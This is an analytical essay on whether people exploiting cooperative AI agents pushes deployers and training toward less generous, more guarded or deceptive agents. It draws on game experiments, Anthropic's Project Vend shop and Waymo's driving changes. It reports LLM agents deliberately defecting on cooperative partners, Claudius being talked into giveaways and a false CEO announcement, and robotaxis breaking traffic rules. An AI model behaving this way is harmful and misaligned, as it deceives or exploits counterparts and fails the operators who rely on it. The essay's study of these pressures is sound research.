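# Will exploitation by people make AI agents less generous? Market and training pressure on cooperative AI

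## Why might exploitation by people make AI agents less generous?

AI agents are computer systems that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision, such as driving cars, handling complaints, buying, selling and negotiating. Much of this work involves dealing with people who have their own interests, and an agent's success depends partly on how those people treat it. In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (June 2021), Jurgis Karpus, a game theorist and philosopher at the university, asked whether a polite self-driving car should become less polite and more aggressive in order to be useful if drivers will not let it join from a side road.

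Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) raised this question in *Algorithm exploitation*. They found that people expect machines to cooperate about as often as humans do, but exploit the machines more. They added that machines which learn from these interactions may come to expect less cooperation and so offer less themselves. Others have since extended the worry from cars to AI systems in general. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) warn that exploitation "may become the rule" where rules require an AI system to cooperate with every user.

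Exploitation here means taking a larger gain from a partner's cooperation without cooperating in return. A generous agent gives up some of its own payoff to benefit its counterpart (the person or agent on the other side of the deal), or cooperates without assurance of return. A guarded agent asks for evidence, limits its concessions or withholds trust to avoid being exploited.

### The argument in four premises

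The argument that exploitation will turn generous agents into less generous ones runs as follows:

1. People exploit generous agents.
2. Someone who controls the agent's design bears the loss, in money, data or reputation.
3. That party, or a training process, keeps whatever loses less.
4. What loses less is a less generous disposition, meaning a stable tendency across situations to concede less, trust less or deceive more.

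If all four hold, ungenerous machines can spread without anybody wanting them. But each can fail, and for its own reasons.

Findings on whether people exploit machines are mixed. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, lists the machine penalty (the drop in cooperation when people believe their partner is a machine) as a recurring result, but concludes that AI does not consistently erode or strengthen cooperation. Culture also seems to matter. According to LMU Munich's *Philosophy* (2025), people in Japan treat robots and AI agents more respectfully than people in Western societies do.

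A loss from exploitation changes an agent only if it affects someone who can change the agent. When a self-driving car waits ten minutes at a junction, the delay harms the passenger rather than the car, and it harms the company that runs the car only if passengers complain or leave. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own work, since machines get no benefit from money, and they call for experiments in which the machine's payoff matters to another person. The loss can also be in data, because if people learn that an agent accepts false claims, the record of its conversations becomes worse material for training its successor.

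The premise about keeping what loses less describes selection pressure, which is any process by which people or procedures keep dispositions that earn more and drop those that earn less. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish this from competitive pressure, which can exist even where adaptation is impossible. For example, a firm can lose business to rivals with tougher agents while its own agent stays the same.

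The remaining step, from "loses less" to "is less generous", looks like the weakest of the four. A simple game shows why this step is tempting and where it can fail.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the agent's payoff first and the counterpart's second.

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
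|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each number has a customary letter. T, the temptation, is the 5 that a player gets by defecting on a cooperator. R, the reward, is the 3 that each gets when both cooperate. P, the punishment, is the 1 that each gets when both defect. S, the sucker's payoff, is the 0 that a player gets by cooperating alone. The ordering T > R > P > S makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out. Theorists often also require that R be at least the average of T and S. Here R is 3 and the average is 2.5, so two steady cooperators do better than two players who take turns exploiting each other.

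In a common version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both defect, each gets 1 point, when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Compared with cooperating, a person who defects against a cooperative agent gains 2 points, and the agent loses 3.

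In a single round where the counterpart can't respond, though, a selfish agent earns more than a generous one whether or not people exploit it, because defecting gains it 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Exploitation can make defection the better choice when the counterpart can respond. Suppose the agent moves first and the counterpart sees the move before answering. A share r of people answer in kind, and the rest defect regardless. Opening with cooperation earns the agent 3r on average, while opening with defection always earns 1, so cooperation is the better opening if more than a third of people return it.

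In one of the experiments by Karpus and colleagues, 75% of participants returned a human partner's cooperation and 34% returned a machine's. The stakes in that game differed from those in the table, and a machine would have earned more by not cooperating at all. With the table's payoffs, the drop from 75% to 34% would cut the average return on opening with cooperation from 2.25 to 1.02. Defection earns 1, so nearly all of the financial case for a generous opening move would disappear. If the rate fell only to 60%, cooperation would still earn 1.8.

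An exploited agent does not have to start defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an optional version of the game in which either player can decline to play, for a payoff somewhere between P and R. If that payoff is 2, an agent facing a known exploiter earns 2 by declining and 1 by defecting, so declining is a better defence than retaliation. A company can also reduce its losses without changing the agent's disposition. It could pursue the people who cheat, or pass the agent off as a human. Karpus and colleagues raise the second idea with some unease, because people who cannot tell which partners are machines may start treating other humans worse.

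### Three routes of pressure

Hammond and colleagues compare training a model to the growth of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine which organisms survive. Dividing those choices further helps to show three routes by which exploitation might make AI agents less generous.

One reason might be how deployers choose between agents. A deployer is the company or person that puts an agent to work and gains or loses by its results. If a deployer tries two purchasing agents and keeps the one that gets lower prices, it has selected a disposition even though it compared only prices. Hammond and colleagues think this kind of replacement, based on performance after release, could become more important.

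Deployers can also keep the same model and rewrite its instructions. Businesses that build on Claude, Anthropic's language model, steer it through a system prompt, a standing text that accompanies the conversation. Anthropic's guidance is that Claude should generally follow restrictive or unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, and "never offer more than a 10% discount" would presumably qualify. The equivalent in a self-driving car is a change to the driving software, such as Waymo's effort to make its robotaxis "confidently assertive", which a product director described in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Such changes are quick, and the person who decides on them can give a reason for them and undo them.

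Training on results is harder to see and undo. In outcome-based training, a developer rewards an agent for a measured result, such as profit, regardless of the conduct that produced it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to favour whatever raised the score, without anyone choosing the conduct. If concessions to exploiters lowered the score, the agent learns to concede less, possibly to everyone.

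A lot then depends on what the developer measures. Hammond and colleagues suggest that conflict-prone traits such as aggression and dishonesty could become more common when developers select agents on performance relative to other agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If the score is the difference between the two players' earnings, both pairs score zero and mutual cooperation has no advantage over mutual defection, while an agent that exploits a cooperator scores 5.

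Some training pushes agents toward generosity instead. Developers commonly tune models on human ratings, and raters tend to like agreeable answers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests this as a possible explanation for why negotiating agents built on large language models (LLMs) concede too early. So even if people do exploit machines, whether training makes agents more or less generous overall is an open question.

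### Four outcomes, and what each does to benevolence

"Less generous" covers at least four kinds of conduct, which deserve quite different reactions.

**Conditional cooperation** means cooperating when one expects the other side to cooperate. If its expectations are right, an agent that switches to this from always cooperating earns 1 instead of 0 against defectors and still earns 3 with cooperators, who lose nothing from the switch. Hammond and colleagues note that willingness to punish defectors is critical to sustaining cooperation in many contexts, but they consider vengefulness a crude way to do this and prefer carefully calibrated punishments.

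**Hard bargaining** means holding out for a larger share of the surplus, the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, treats unsupported claims of urgency as misaligned behaviour but reports a hardened stance separately, because it can be a legitimate tactic.

**Suspicion** leads an agent to withhold trust from counterparts who have done nothing to lose it. If the agent defects on someone who would have reciprocated cooperation, both end up with a payoff of 1 instead of 3. Anthropic's guidance allows Claude to treat another agent with suspicion if it becomes clear that the agent is adversarial.

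**Deception** means giving the counterpart false beliefs for the agent's gain. It may also have causes unrelated to exploitation. Han and colleagues cite experiments in which people became more likely to behave dishonestly when they delegated a task to a machine, and preferred agents whose design let the dishonesty stay implicit.

To see which of these would erode benevolent design, we need to distinguish generosity from benevolence, which Karpus and colleagues merge by using "benevolent" to mean cooperative. Generosity is how much an agent gives up, while benevolence is whether its design gives the counterpart's interests any weight of their own. A person who stops lending money to a friend who never repays it has become less generous towards him, but may wish him just as well as before. Anthropic's guidance makes a similar distinction in saying that Claude should be honest and considerate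 towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests.

The payoffs can be used to test whether an agent is protecting itself or exploiting others. Suppose the agent plays one round, with no future dealings, against a counterpart who is certain to defect. It gets 0 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so defecting shows only self-protection. If the counterpart is instead certain to cooperate, the agent gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and an agent that defects has become an exploiter itself.

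AI agents can protect themselves from exploitation and still exploit cooperative partners. In the contract games of *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), LLM agents responded to defection by defecting in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games. Agents playing customers also earned at least as much as a rule-abiding customer, but only by frequently defecting on cooperative suppliers. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 93.6% of customer defections as deliberate. These results mean that an agent's skill at protecting itself is not evidence of goodwill, though the experiment does not trace the agents' defections on cooperative suppliers to exploitation by people.

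Conditional cooperation leaves benevolence intact by this standard. So does hard bargaining, even though the counterpart will pay more, as long as the agent's claims are true and the counterpart can walk away. Suspicion is a mixed case because it requires no ill will but burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Deception is a clear loss of benevolence because it works by preventing the counterpart from judging their own interests.

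### Own users and third parties

The strength of the pressure also depends on who does the exploiting. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her*, a driver named Rojas says she goes ahead of Waymo cars at stop signs even when it is not her turn, because she knows they will stop. She is a third party who delays Waymo and its passenger without paying for the ride. Waymo still has reasons of safety, law and public opinion to yield to her, but it would not lose a fare from her by yielding less.

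Commercial pressure towards guardedness should be weaker, and could even reverse, when the person exploiting an agent is a customer of the business that uses it. If a shopper talks a shop's service agent into a refund that the shop does not owe, the shop bears the loss. But a more guarded agent would annoy honest shoppers as well as the dishonest one.

Anthropic's guidance distinguishes principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from everyone else in the conversation, whose interests it should still consider. The shop is a principal as the operator and the shopper is one as the user, so the agent is supposed to help a person whose gain may be its operator's loss. If the shopper sends an AI agent to ask for the same refund, that agent is a non-principal, and Claude has no duty to follow its instructions. The same money is at stake, but the shop's agent has much more room to be guarded with the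 shopper's agent than with the shopper.

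## Do people exploit cooperative machines?

Much of the evidence that people exploit cooperative machines comes from nine experiments by Karpus and colleagues. The 1,975 participants were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They played one-shot games, in which the players have no future dealings, against either an anonymous person or an AI agent. The AI copied the rate at which people in the same role had cooperated.

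Earlier studies had found that people cooperate less with machines, but hadn't established why. People might mistrust machines and protect themselves against selfish behavior, or they might expect machines to cooperate and exploit that. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers recorded both what participants did and what they expected their partner to do.

The first four experiments used four standard games, with points worth two cents each:

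- **Trust** (403 participants). The first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player then either gives both 70 or takes 100 and leaves the first with nothing.
- **Prisoner's Dilemma** (201 participants). Both choose at once. Mutual cooperation pays 70 each and mutual defection 30 each, while a lone defector gets 100 and the other player 0.
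- **Chicken** (204 participants). This is similar, but mutual defection pays nothing and a lone cooperator gets 20, so a player who expects defection does better to cooperate.
- **Stag Hunt** (205 participants). Mutual cooperation pays 100 each. A defector gets 50 whatever the other does, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
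|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

### Why this looks like exploitation and not mistrust

Expectations of humans and machines did not differ significantly in any of these games. The clearest evidence is the second player's choice in Trust. The partner has already cooperated and can do nothing more, so the second player has nothing left to mistrust. The share who returned the favour was still 41 percentage points lower when the partner was a machine.

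Results from the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken support the same conclusion less directly. Among participants who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, the figures were 73% and 57%. Cooperation was lower with an AI in both games, whereas general pessimism about machines would have lowered it in the Prisoner's Dilemma and raised it in Chicken, where expecting defection is a reason to cooperate.

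But the evidence from those two games is much weaker than that from Trust. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, the p-values for both overall gaps would be just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The Trust gap would be clearly significant with either test.

The Stag Hunt game tested whether people simply enjoy beating machines. A player who defects on a cooperator in that game finishes 50 points ahead of the partner but earns 50 points less than by cooperating. Few people defected, and the rate did not differ significantly between human and AI partners. So people seem to have exploited the machine to earn more points rather than to beat it.

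In four further experiments, the researchers changed how they described the AI. They told half the participants that the AI earned money for an institution it represented, and told the other half nothing about how it reasoned. The result held among the 422 people who played Trust but was weaker among the 214 who played Chicken, where more people cooperated than before. The researchers attributed this increase in cooperation partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution, perhaps because they ran these sessions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

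### What the Reciprocity game adds

The Trust game has a weakness as a test of exploitation. The first player hands over the decision hoping to get 70 points instead of 30, so the move may be selfish and the second player may not feel indebted. For the ninth experiment, Karpus and colleagues designed a game called Reciprocity, in which one player could cooperate only out of kindness.

Player one first chooses whether to stop or continue. If player one continues, player two can stop or pass the decision back. Passing it back is risky and cannot earn player two more than stopping would. If player two passes it back, player one either splits four stars equally or takes all four. Each star is worth 50 cents.

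Of the 326 participants, those playing as player one were about equally willing to continue at the start with a human partner (86%) and with an AI (91%). After player two had been kind, 43% shared with a human and 22% with an AI, so most people paired with an AI kept everything.

But 57% did the same to a human. People returned a kindness from an AI about half as often as one from a human, and the rate was not high even with humans. The groups at this last step were small, with 49 people facing a human and 51 an AI.

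Participants who took everything reported significantly less guilt if the victim was an AI. This fits the simple explanation that guilt helps keep people cooperating and machines don't trigger it. Karpus and colleagues also suggest that people may see a machine's cooperation as programmed rather than as a sacrifice, so there is nothing to repay. They add that exploiting a machine without feelings may be perfectly rational. The data don't show which explanation is right.

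The researchers cite evidence that Mechanical Turk workers favour one another. Solidarity among workers could therefore explain some of the gap between how people treat human and machine partners, and the gap might shrink in a population where the human partner is just a stranger.

### Does the machine penalty appear elsewhere?

The machine penalty, which covers both mistrust and exploitation, varies a lot in size. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 146 studies that compared human partners with machines of equal performance. Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money with a partner who has no say in the split, was 0.65 standard deviations lower towards machines. Moral engagement, which includes guilt, was 0.38 lower. Trust, measured by what people did, was practically the same, differing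 by 0.02.

This again matches the Karpus pattern, in which people rely on machines as much as on humans but give them less. The result for strategic choices in economic games fits that pattern less well. The difference there was only 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 lower to 0.01 higher, which Zhou and colleagues count as not significant. This category averages choices driven by payoffs, trust and fairness, which could hide a drop in reciprocity. Still, the large difference for prosocial behaviour comes from only nine studies, compared with thirteen for the small one in economic games.

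Results from the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in particular have been inconsistent. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had people play it in a laboratory, both once and for a limited number of rounds, against other people or an artificial agent. In the one-shot games, it made no difference whether the partner was a person or the agent. In the repeated games, people cooperated less with the agent and were more likely to defect on it while expecting it to cooperate, even though it acted on behalf of a human. That detail partly answers the objection that nobody loses when a machine loses.

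Repetition alone does not protect a machine from exploitation. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues that used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when the researchers told people they were playing with a bot.

### Groups that include a machine

The penalty may disappear when machines work alongside several people at once, as they often do. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, placed one programmed player in each group of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so players got back only 0.375 tokens for each token they contributed and always earned more by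 keeping it.

Some groups were told that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. Among the 236 participants in the final sample, average contributions under the two labels differed by 0.4 tokens, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens. People's contributions depended on what they and the rest of the group had given in the previous round.

This is weaker evidence against exploitation than it looks. Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't single out a generous player. Their contributions did not differ significantly even between a programmed player that gave everything and one that gave nothing. Anyone who held back tokens was also taking from two humans, not just the machine.

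Mutzner and colleagues accept that both features limit the result. They cite Makovi and colleagues (2025), who did find a machine penalty in groups where participants believed all their partners were machines, and who tested rewards and punishments as remedies. They also cite *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025), a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with 402 participants, which they say found no significant difference in cooperation between human and AI partners. Participants in that experiment faced a single partner, so hidden contributions cannot explain its result.

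### Talking to the machine first

In most of these games people could not talk to their partner, but in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) some could. In that study, 234 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 180 against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 and 54 against each other. Each person played seven matches, and after every round the match had an 80% chance of continuing. Participants facing the AI could not chat, could chat once before each match, or could chat before every round.

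Without chat, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single conversation before the match raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than a percentage point. People who chatted every round with another human cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, although the gap faded in later matches.

The comparison with human partners is imperfect because pairs of humans had 40 seconds to chat each round, while people facing the AI had 120 to allow for slow responses, and the two treatments ran at different universities. The experiment also had no group of humans playing humans without chat. It therefore shows that talk raises cooperation with an AI, but not that talk removed an existing tendency to cooperate less with an AI than with a human.

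Self-interest could explain much of the cooperation. In each round, two cooperators earned 30 points each and two defectors 17 each, while a lone defector earned 37. GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating and then mostly copied the participant's previous move, a strategy called tit-for-tat. Matches averaged five rounds, so always cooperating with such a partner earns 150 points on average. Always defecting earns 37 in the first round and 17 in each later one, or 105 on average. A participant who understood this had no reason to exploit the machine, whatever they felt about it.

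Yet without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of matches, and the human defected first in 99.6% of those breakdowns. One conversation cut the breakdown rate to 27%. Anwar and Georgalos think talking lets the two sides settle on cooperation, since the AI then does what it said it would do.

An earlier experiment, *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), had a similar result. When a partner proposed cooperation and kept to it, about 60% to 80% of participants also proposed, promised and chose cooperation, whether the partner was human or AI. But a machine's willingness to cooperate may not be enough to draw as much cooperation as a human does. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), which had 1,152 participants, only agents with a fair persona matched humans, while those with a cooperative persona drew less cooperation.

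### Japan and the United States

The participants in the original experiments were American. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated Trust and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions and similar payments, and compared the results with the American data from 2021.

| | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
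|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player cooperated | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperated | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The researchers had predicted that people in Japan would exploit machines too, though possibly less, but found no significant difference in how participants there treated human and AI partners. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, and Americans at 0.7. Guilt is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but the guilt comparison was exploratory, and participants rated their guilt after making their choice.

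The data do not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that exploitation of this kind is absent in Japan. In Trust, the Japanese sample returned an AI's cooperation 10 points less often than a human's, and a study of this size could easily miss a real gap that large. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. That difference is clear in Trust and in the two games combined, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone.

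For a deployer, how often people exploit the machine matters more than the gap between how they treat machines and humans. In Japan, 44% of second players still took the 100 points from an AI that had trusted them. In this version of Trust, a first player who hands over the decision gets 70 points if the second player cooperates and nothing otherwise, while one who stops gets a guaranteed 30. Handing over the decision therefore yields more on average if over 43% of second players cooperate. An agent that always trusted would average about 39 points in Japan, more than the guaranteed 30, but only about 24 in the United States.

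LMU Munich reports a conjecture by Karpus that driverless taxis could catch on in Tokyo well before they are common in Western cities. This extrapolates far from a game with a maximum bonus of ¥200, roughly two dollars.

### From small bonuses to commerce

People exploited the machine most when it had already cooperated, the person moved last, and the machine could neither talk nor respond. The one-shot Trust and Reciprocity games meet all these conditions. The number of rounds seems to matter less than whether defecting has consequences, which may be why Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found more exploitation in repeated games than in single ones. In a game with a fixed end, people can learn over several rounds that the agent cooperates, then defect when it can no longer respond.

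The sums were small. American participants received 50 cents for taking part and could earn up to two dollars more. A person who took 100 points from a trusting machine instead of sharing gained 60 cents, and the machine lost $1.40. Larger sums would make exploitation more tempting, but they usually come with contracts, accounts and a risk of getting caught, so it is hard to say whether people would exploit machines more or less in commerce. Participants were also told exactly what defection would pay, whereas customers have to find out that an agent gives in easily, although those who do can tell others.

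Some real encounters resemble the laboratory conditions. A driver who cuts off a robotaxi doesn't communicate with it and will probably face no consequences later. A shopper asking a service agent for a refund, however, has an account, talks with the agent and may want to buy from the company again. The chat experiment seems to be the better guide to the shopper's case, with one important difference. When people could not chat, GPT-5.2 punished defection for long stretches, often until the match ended. A service agent that grants every refund would impose no such penalty, so the shopper would have much less reason to cooperate.

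## What do deployers do when their agents are exploited?

A shop whose service agent grants every refund loses money, and the shop can respond in at least three ways. It can give the agent a tougher disposition, so that the agent concedes less when the choice is its own. It can add procedures, such as checking claims, capping spending or having a person approve each deal. Or it can withdraw the agent, completely or only from the tasks where it loses money.

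Procedural checks can cut losses without changing the agent's attitude toward people. A shop assistant who now needs a manager's signature for a refund may feel as much goodwill toward customers as before.

### A shop run by Claude

The best-documented case is a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which a Claude model (Sonnet 3.7) ran the shop for about a month in 2025. Anthropic set up the experiment with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit.

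The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to get Claudius to misbehave. They talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and it let many other people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed this was a problem and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

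The shop lost money, though Anthropic didn't publish how much of the loss came from exploitation. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost. Anthropic first attributed this to Claudius quoting prices without doing any research, and later said that mischievous employees had goaded the agent into it. Other mistakes had nothing to do with pressure from customers. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

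Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it far too willing to grant requests. The company proposed stronger instructions, better tools and, in the longer term, training that rewards sound business decisions.

### Procedure did more than toughness

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the shop's second phase, describes what the company did next. It switched to newer Claude models but did not train one specially for shopkeeping. The main changes aimed at bad deals were these:

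| Change | Kind of response | Effect that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius must research price and delivery time before answering a product request | Procedure | Higher prices and longer waits, but among the most effective changes |
| Payment links let Claudius collect money before ordering | Procedure | Less risk of customers not paying (no figure) |
| The stock system always shows what each item cost | Procedure | Less risk of selling at a loss (no figure) |
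| Stronger instructions, partly to stop unwise discounts | Tougher disposition | Helped (no figure) |
| An AI manager sets targets and approves financial decisions | Both | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways, but three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit |

The payment links are the clearest response to exploitation, because Anthropic said they were meant to protect Claudius from "being bilked by unscrupulous customers". Anthropic also still didn't let Claudius make payments directly, so that a person had to check each purchase.

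The AI manager, named Seymour Cash, was less successful. It told Claudius never to accept a profit margin below 50%, and it refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it granted about eight times as many. The extra refunds and credits were also worse for the shop than discounts, because they gave up the entire price. Anthropic thought the shop might have started making money despite the manager. The manager ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, which suggests that an approval step is useful only if the approver is harder to persuade than the agent.

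Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared during the second phase. The cause is hard to identify because Anthropic replaced the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, and employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. Anthropic judged that forcing Claudius to follow procedures was one of the most important factors.

Claudius remained eager to please. An employee persuaded it, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for one of the names proposed for the AI manager. Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff was the new CEO, and the people overseeing the project had to take back control. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered the employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

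Honest customers did pay more and wait longer under the new procedures. But an agent can ask everyone to pay in advance without suspecting anyone in particular. By the standard of benevolence set out earlier, that is a much smaller loss than if the agent treated each request as a likely fraud.

Project Vend was also an unusual business because its customers worked for the deployer, were having fun, and produced useful research for Anthropic with each trick they found. An ordinary shop might have withdrawn the agent after the same results, but Anthropic opened more branches in New York and London. It also lent Claudius to The Wall Street Journal, where reporters also found ways to get things for free.

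### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo chose to make its cars drive more assertively, but it did not give exploitation as its reason. Sellers's *Robotaxi hooligans* reports that the cars were known for years for hanging back at junctions and giving way at four-way stops, but now push into gaps and accelerate faster from lights. electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) adds that they hesitate less, pass obstacles more closely and overtake more quickly.

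Chris Ludwick, the Waymo product director who called the new style "confidently assertive", told The Wall Street Journal that Waymo needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. The change is close to the one Karpus wondered about in 2021, but Ludwick gave traffic as the reason, not drivers who take advantage of the cars.

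Exploitation could still be part of the problem. Drivers like Rojas, who cuts ahead of Waymos at stop signs, make a passive car wait longer, which delays the traffic behind it. But a car that waits for an unusually large gap would delay traffic even if every other driver were courteous. To separate the two causes, we'd need to know how often people take a Waymo's turn and how much delay this causes, and there seem to be no public figures on either.

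The new driving style also affects people who never exploited the cars. Schreiber, a pedestrian, told the Journal that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it on a crosswalk. The Journal's other examples include illegal U-turns and cars that slow down at stop signs without fully stopping. An illegal U-turn doesn't protect a car from drivers who cut in front of it, so exploitation can't explain all of the change, even if it contributed.

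### What ordinary businesses don't publish

Customer-service and sales chatbots would be a better test than either case, because a customer's gain from a bad deal is directly the company's loss. To use such a case as evidence, we would need to know whether the company honoured the deal, what it lost, what it changed and why. A screenshot of a chatbot agreeing to an absurd price shows none of this. Companies have little reason to publish these details, because doing so would embarrass them and help the next person who tries to exploit the chatbot.

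Withdrawal in response to exploitation is especially hard to observe. Neither Anthropic nor Waymo withdrew its agent, and a company that does may not explain why. The cause could as easily be running costs or wrong answers as exploitation. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often deployers respond to exploitation by making their agents tougher, adding procedure or withdrawing the agents. Project Vend is informative largely because Anthropic ran it in order to write about it.

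### People program fairer agents, up to a point

Experiments on people who instruct an agent can show what deployers might be inclined to do. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) found that people in two simple games were less selfish when they acted through an agent. This runs against the worry that an agent makes it easier to be selfish by distancing its owner from the other side.

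In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of 20 lottery tickets. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The impunity game is the same except that the proposer keeps their own share after a refusal. Across both games, 197 participants offered 7.2 tickets on average when they programmed an agent and 6.4 when they played in person. The agents only made the offer their owner had entered.

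People were also less willing to accept unfair treatment through an agent. When the other side offered only two or three of the 20 tickets, people playing in person accepted 62% of the time, compared with 39% for those programming an agent. A further experiment suggests that this difference comes from deciding in advance rather than from using a machine. People who had no agent but had to state their decisions in advance accepted 46% of the time, close to the 45% for people with an agent and below the 60% for those deciding on the spot. The researchers think that writing a rule for every possible offer leads people to consider the situation more broadly and rely more on norms of fairness.

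Programming therefore led people to make more generous offers, but it also made them more guarded when they received a bad one. This behavior is closer to conditional cooperation than to selfishness. The refusals cost them money, because a responder who refuses two tickets gets none. Committing to refuse in advance could earn them more if the other side knew about it and made a better offer, as theories of delegation as commitment suggest, but these offers were scripted and could not change.

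The loss was clearer in a negotiation over the sale of mobile phones, with 96 participants. The other side was again scripted and conceded very little. Its first offer was worth 30 points to the seller and its last was worth 140, out of a possible 760.

| | Negotiated in person | Programmed an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reached agreement | 44% | 23% |
| Points conceded between first and last demand | 266 | 80 |
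| Final demand | 307 points | 484 points |

Participants got no lottery tickets without an agreement. The tougher agents avoided bad deals more often but usually left their owners with nothing. This is a problem for the premise that deployers keep whichever agent loses less, since an agent can resist exploitation and still lose more than one that gives in.

Other results are mixed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that groups facing a shared risk cooperated more and succeeded more often when participants delegated to agents, although the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed humans and agents. But *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) cites a trading experiment in which people designed agents that acted more like the self-interested players of game theory than people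 do in person. The paper also suggests that delegation could encourage cooperation by reducing the effect of emotions such as revenge and fear of betrayal. However, de Melo and colleagues mention an experiment in which programming an agent did not affect trust and slightly increased revenge. In 2026, Han and colleagues still list the effect of delegation on cooperation and honesty as an open question.

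### Owners revise their agents after meeting tough partners

It matters more for the argument whether people change their instructions after a bad experience. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) studied this with self-driving cars in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*. Carne summarises the five experiments, which had 1,225 participants, in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*. In the driving scenarios, people chose between running the car's air conditioning for their own comfort and leaving it off for the environment. They generally cooperated more when programming the car than when making the choice as its driver, even when they could reprogram it along the way.

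In the fourth experiment, participants adjusted their programs to how their counterparts behaved. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* reports that programming still led to more cooperation than driving, whether the counterparts cooperated or competed. So people seem to make their agents less cooperative towards uncooperative partners, but to keep some of the benefit of deciding in advance.

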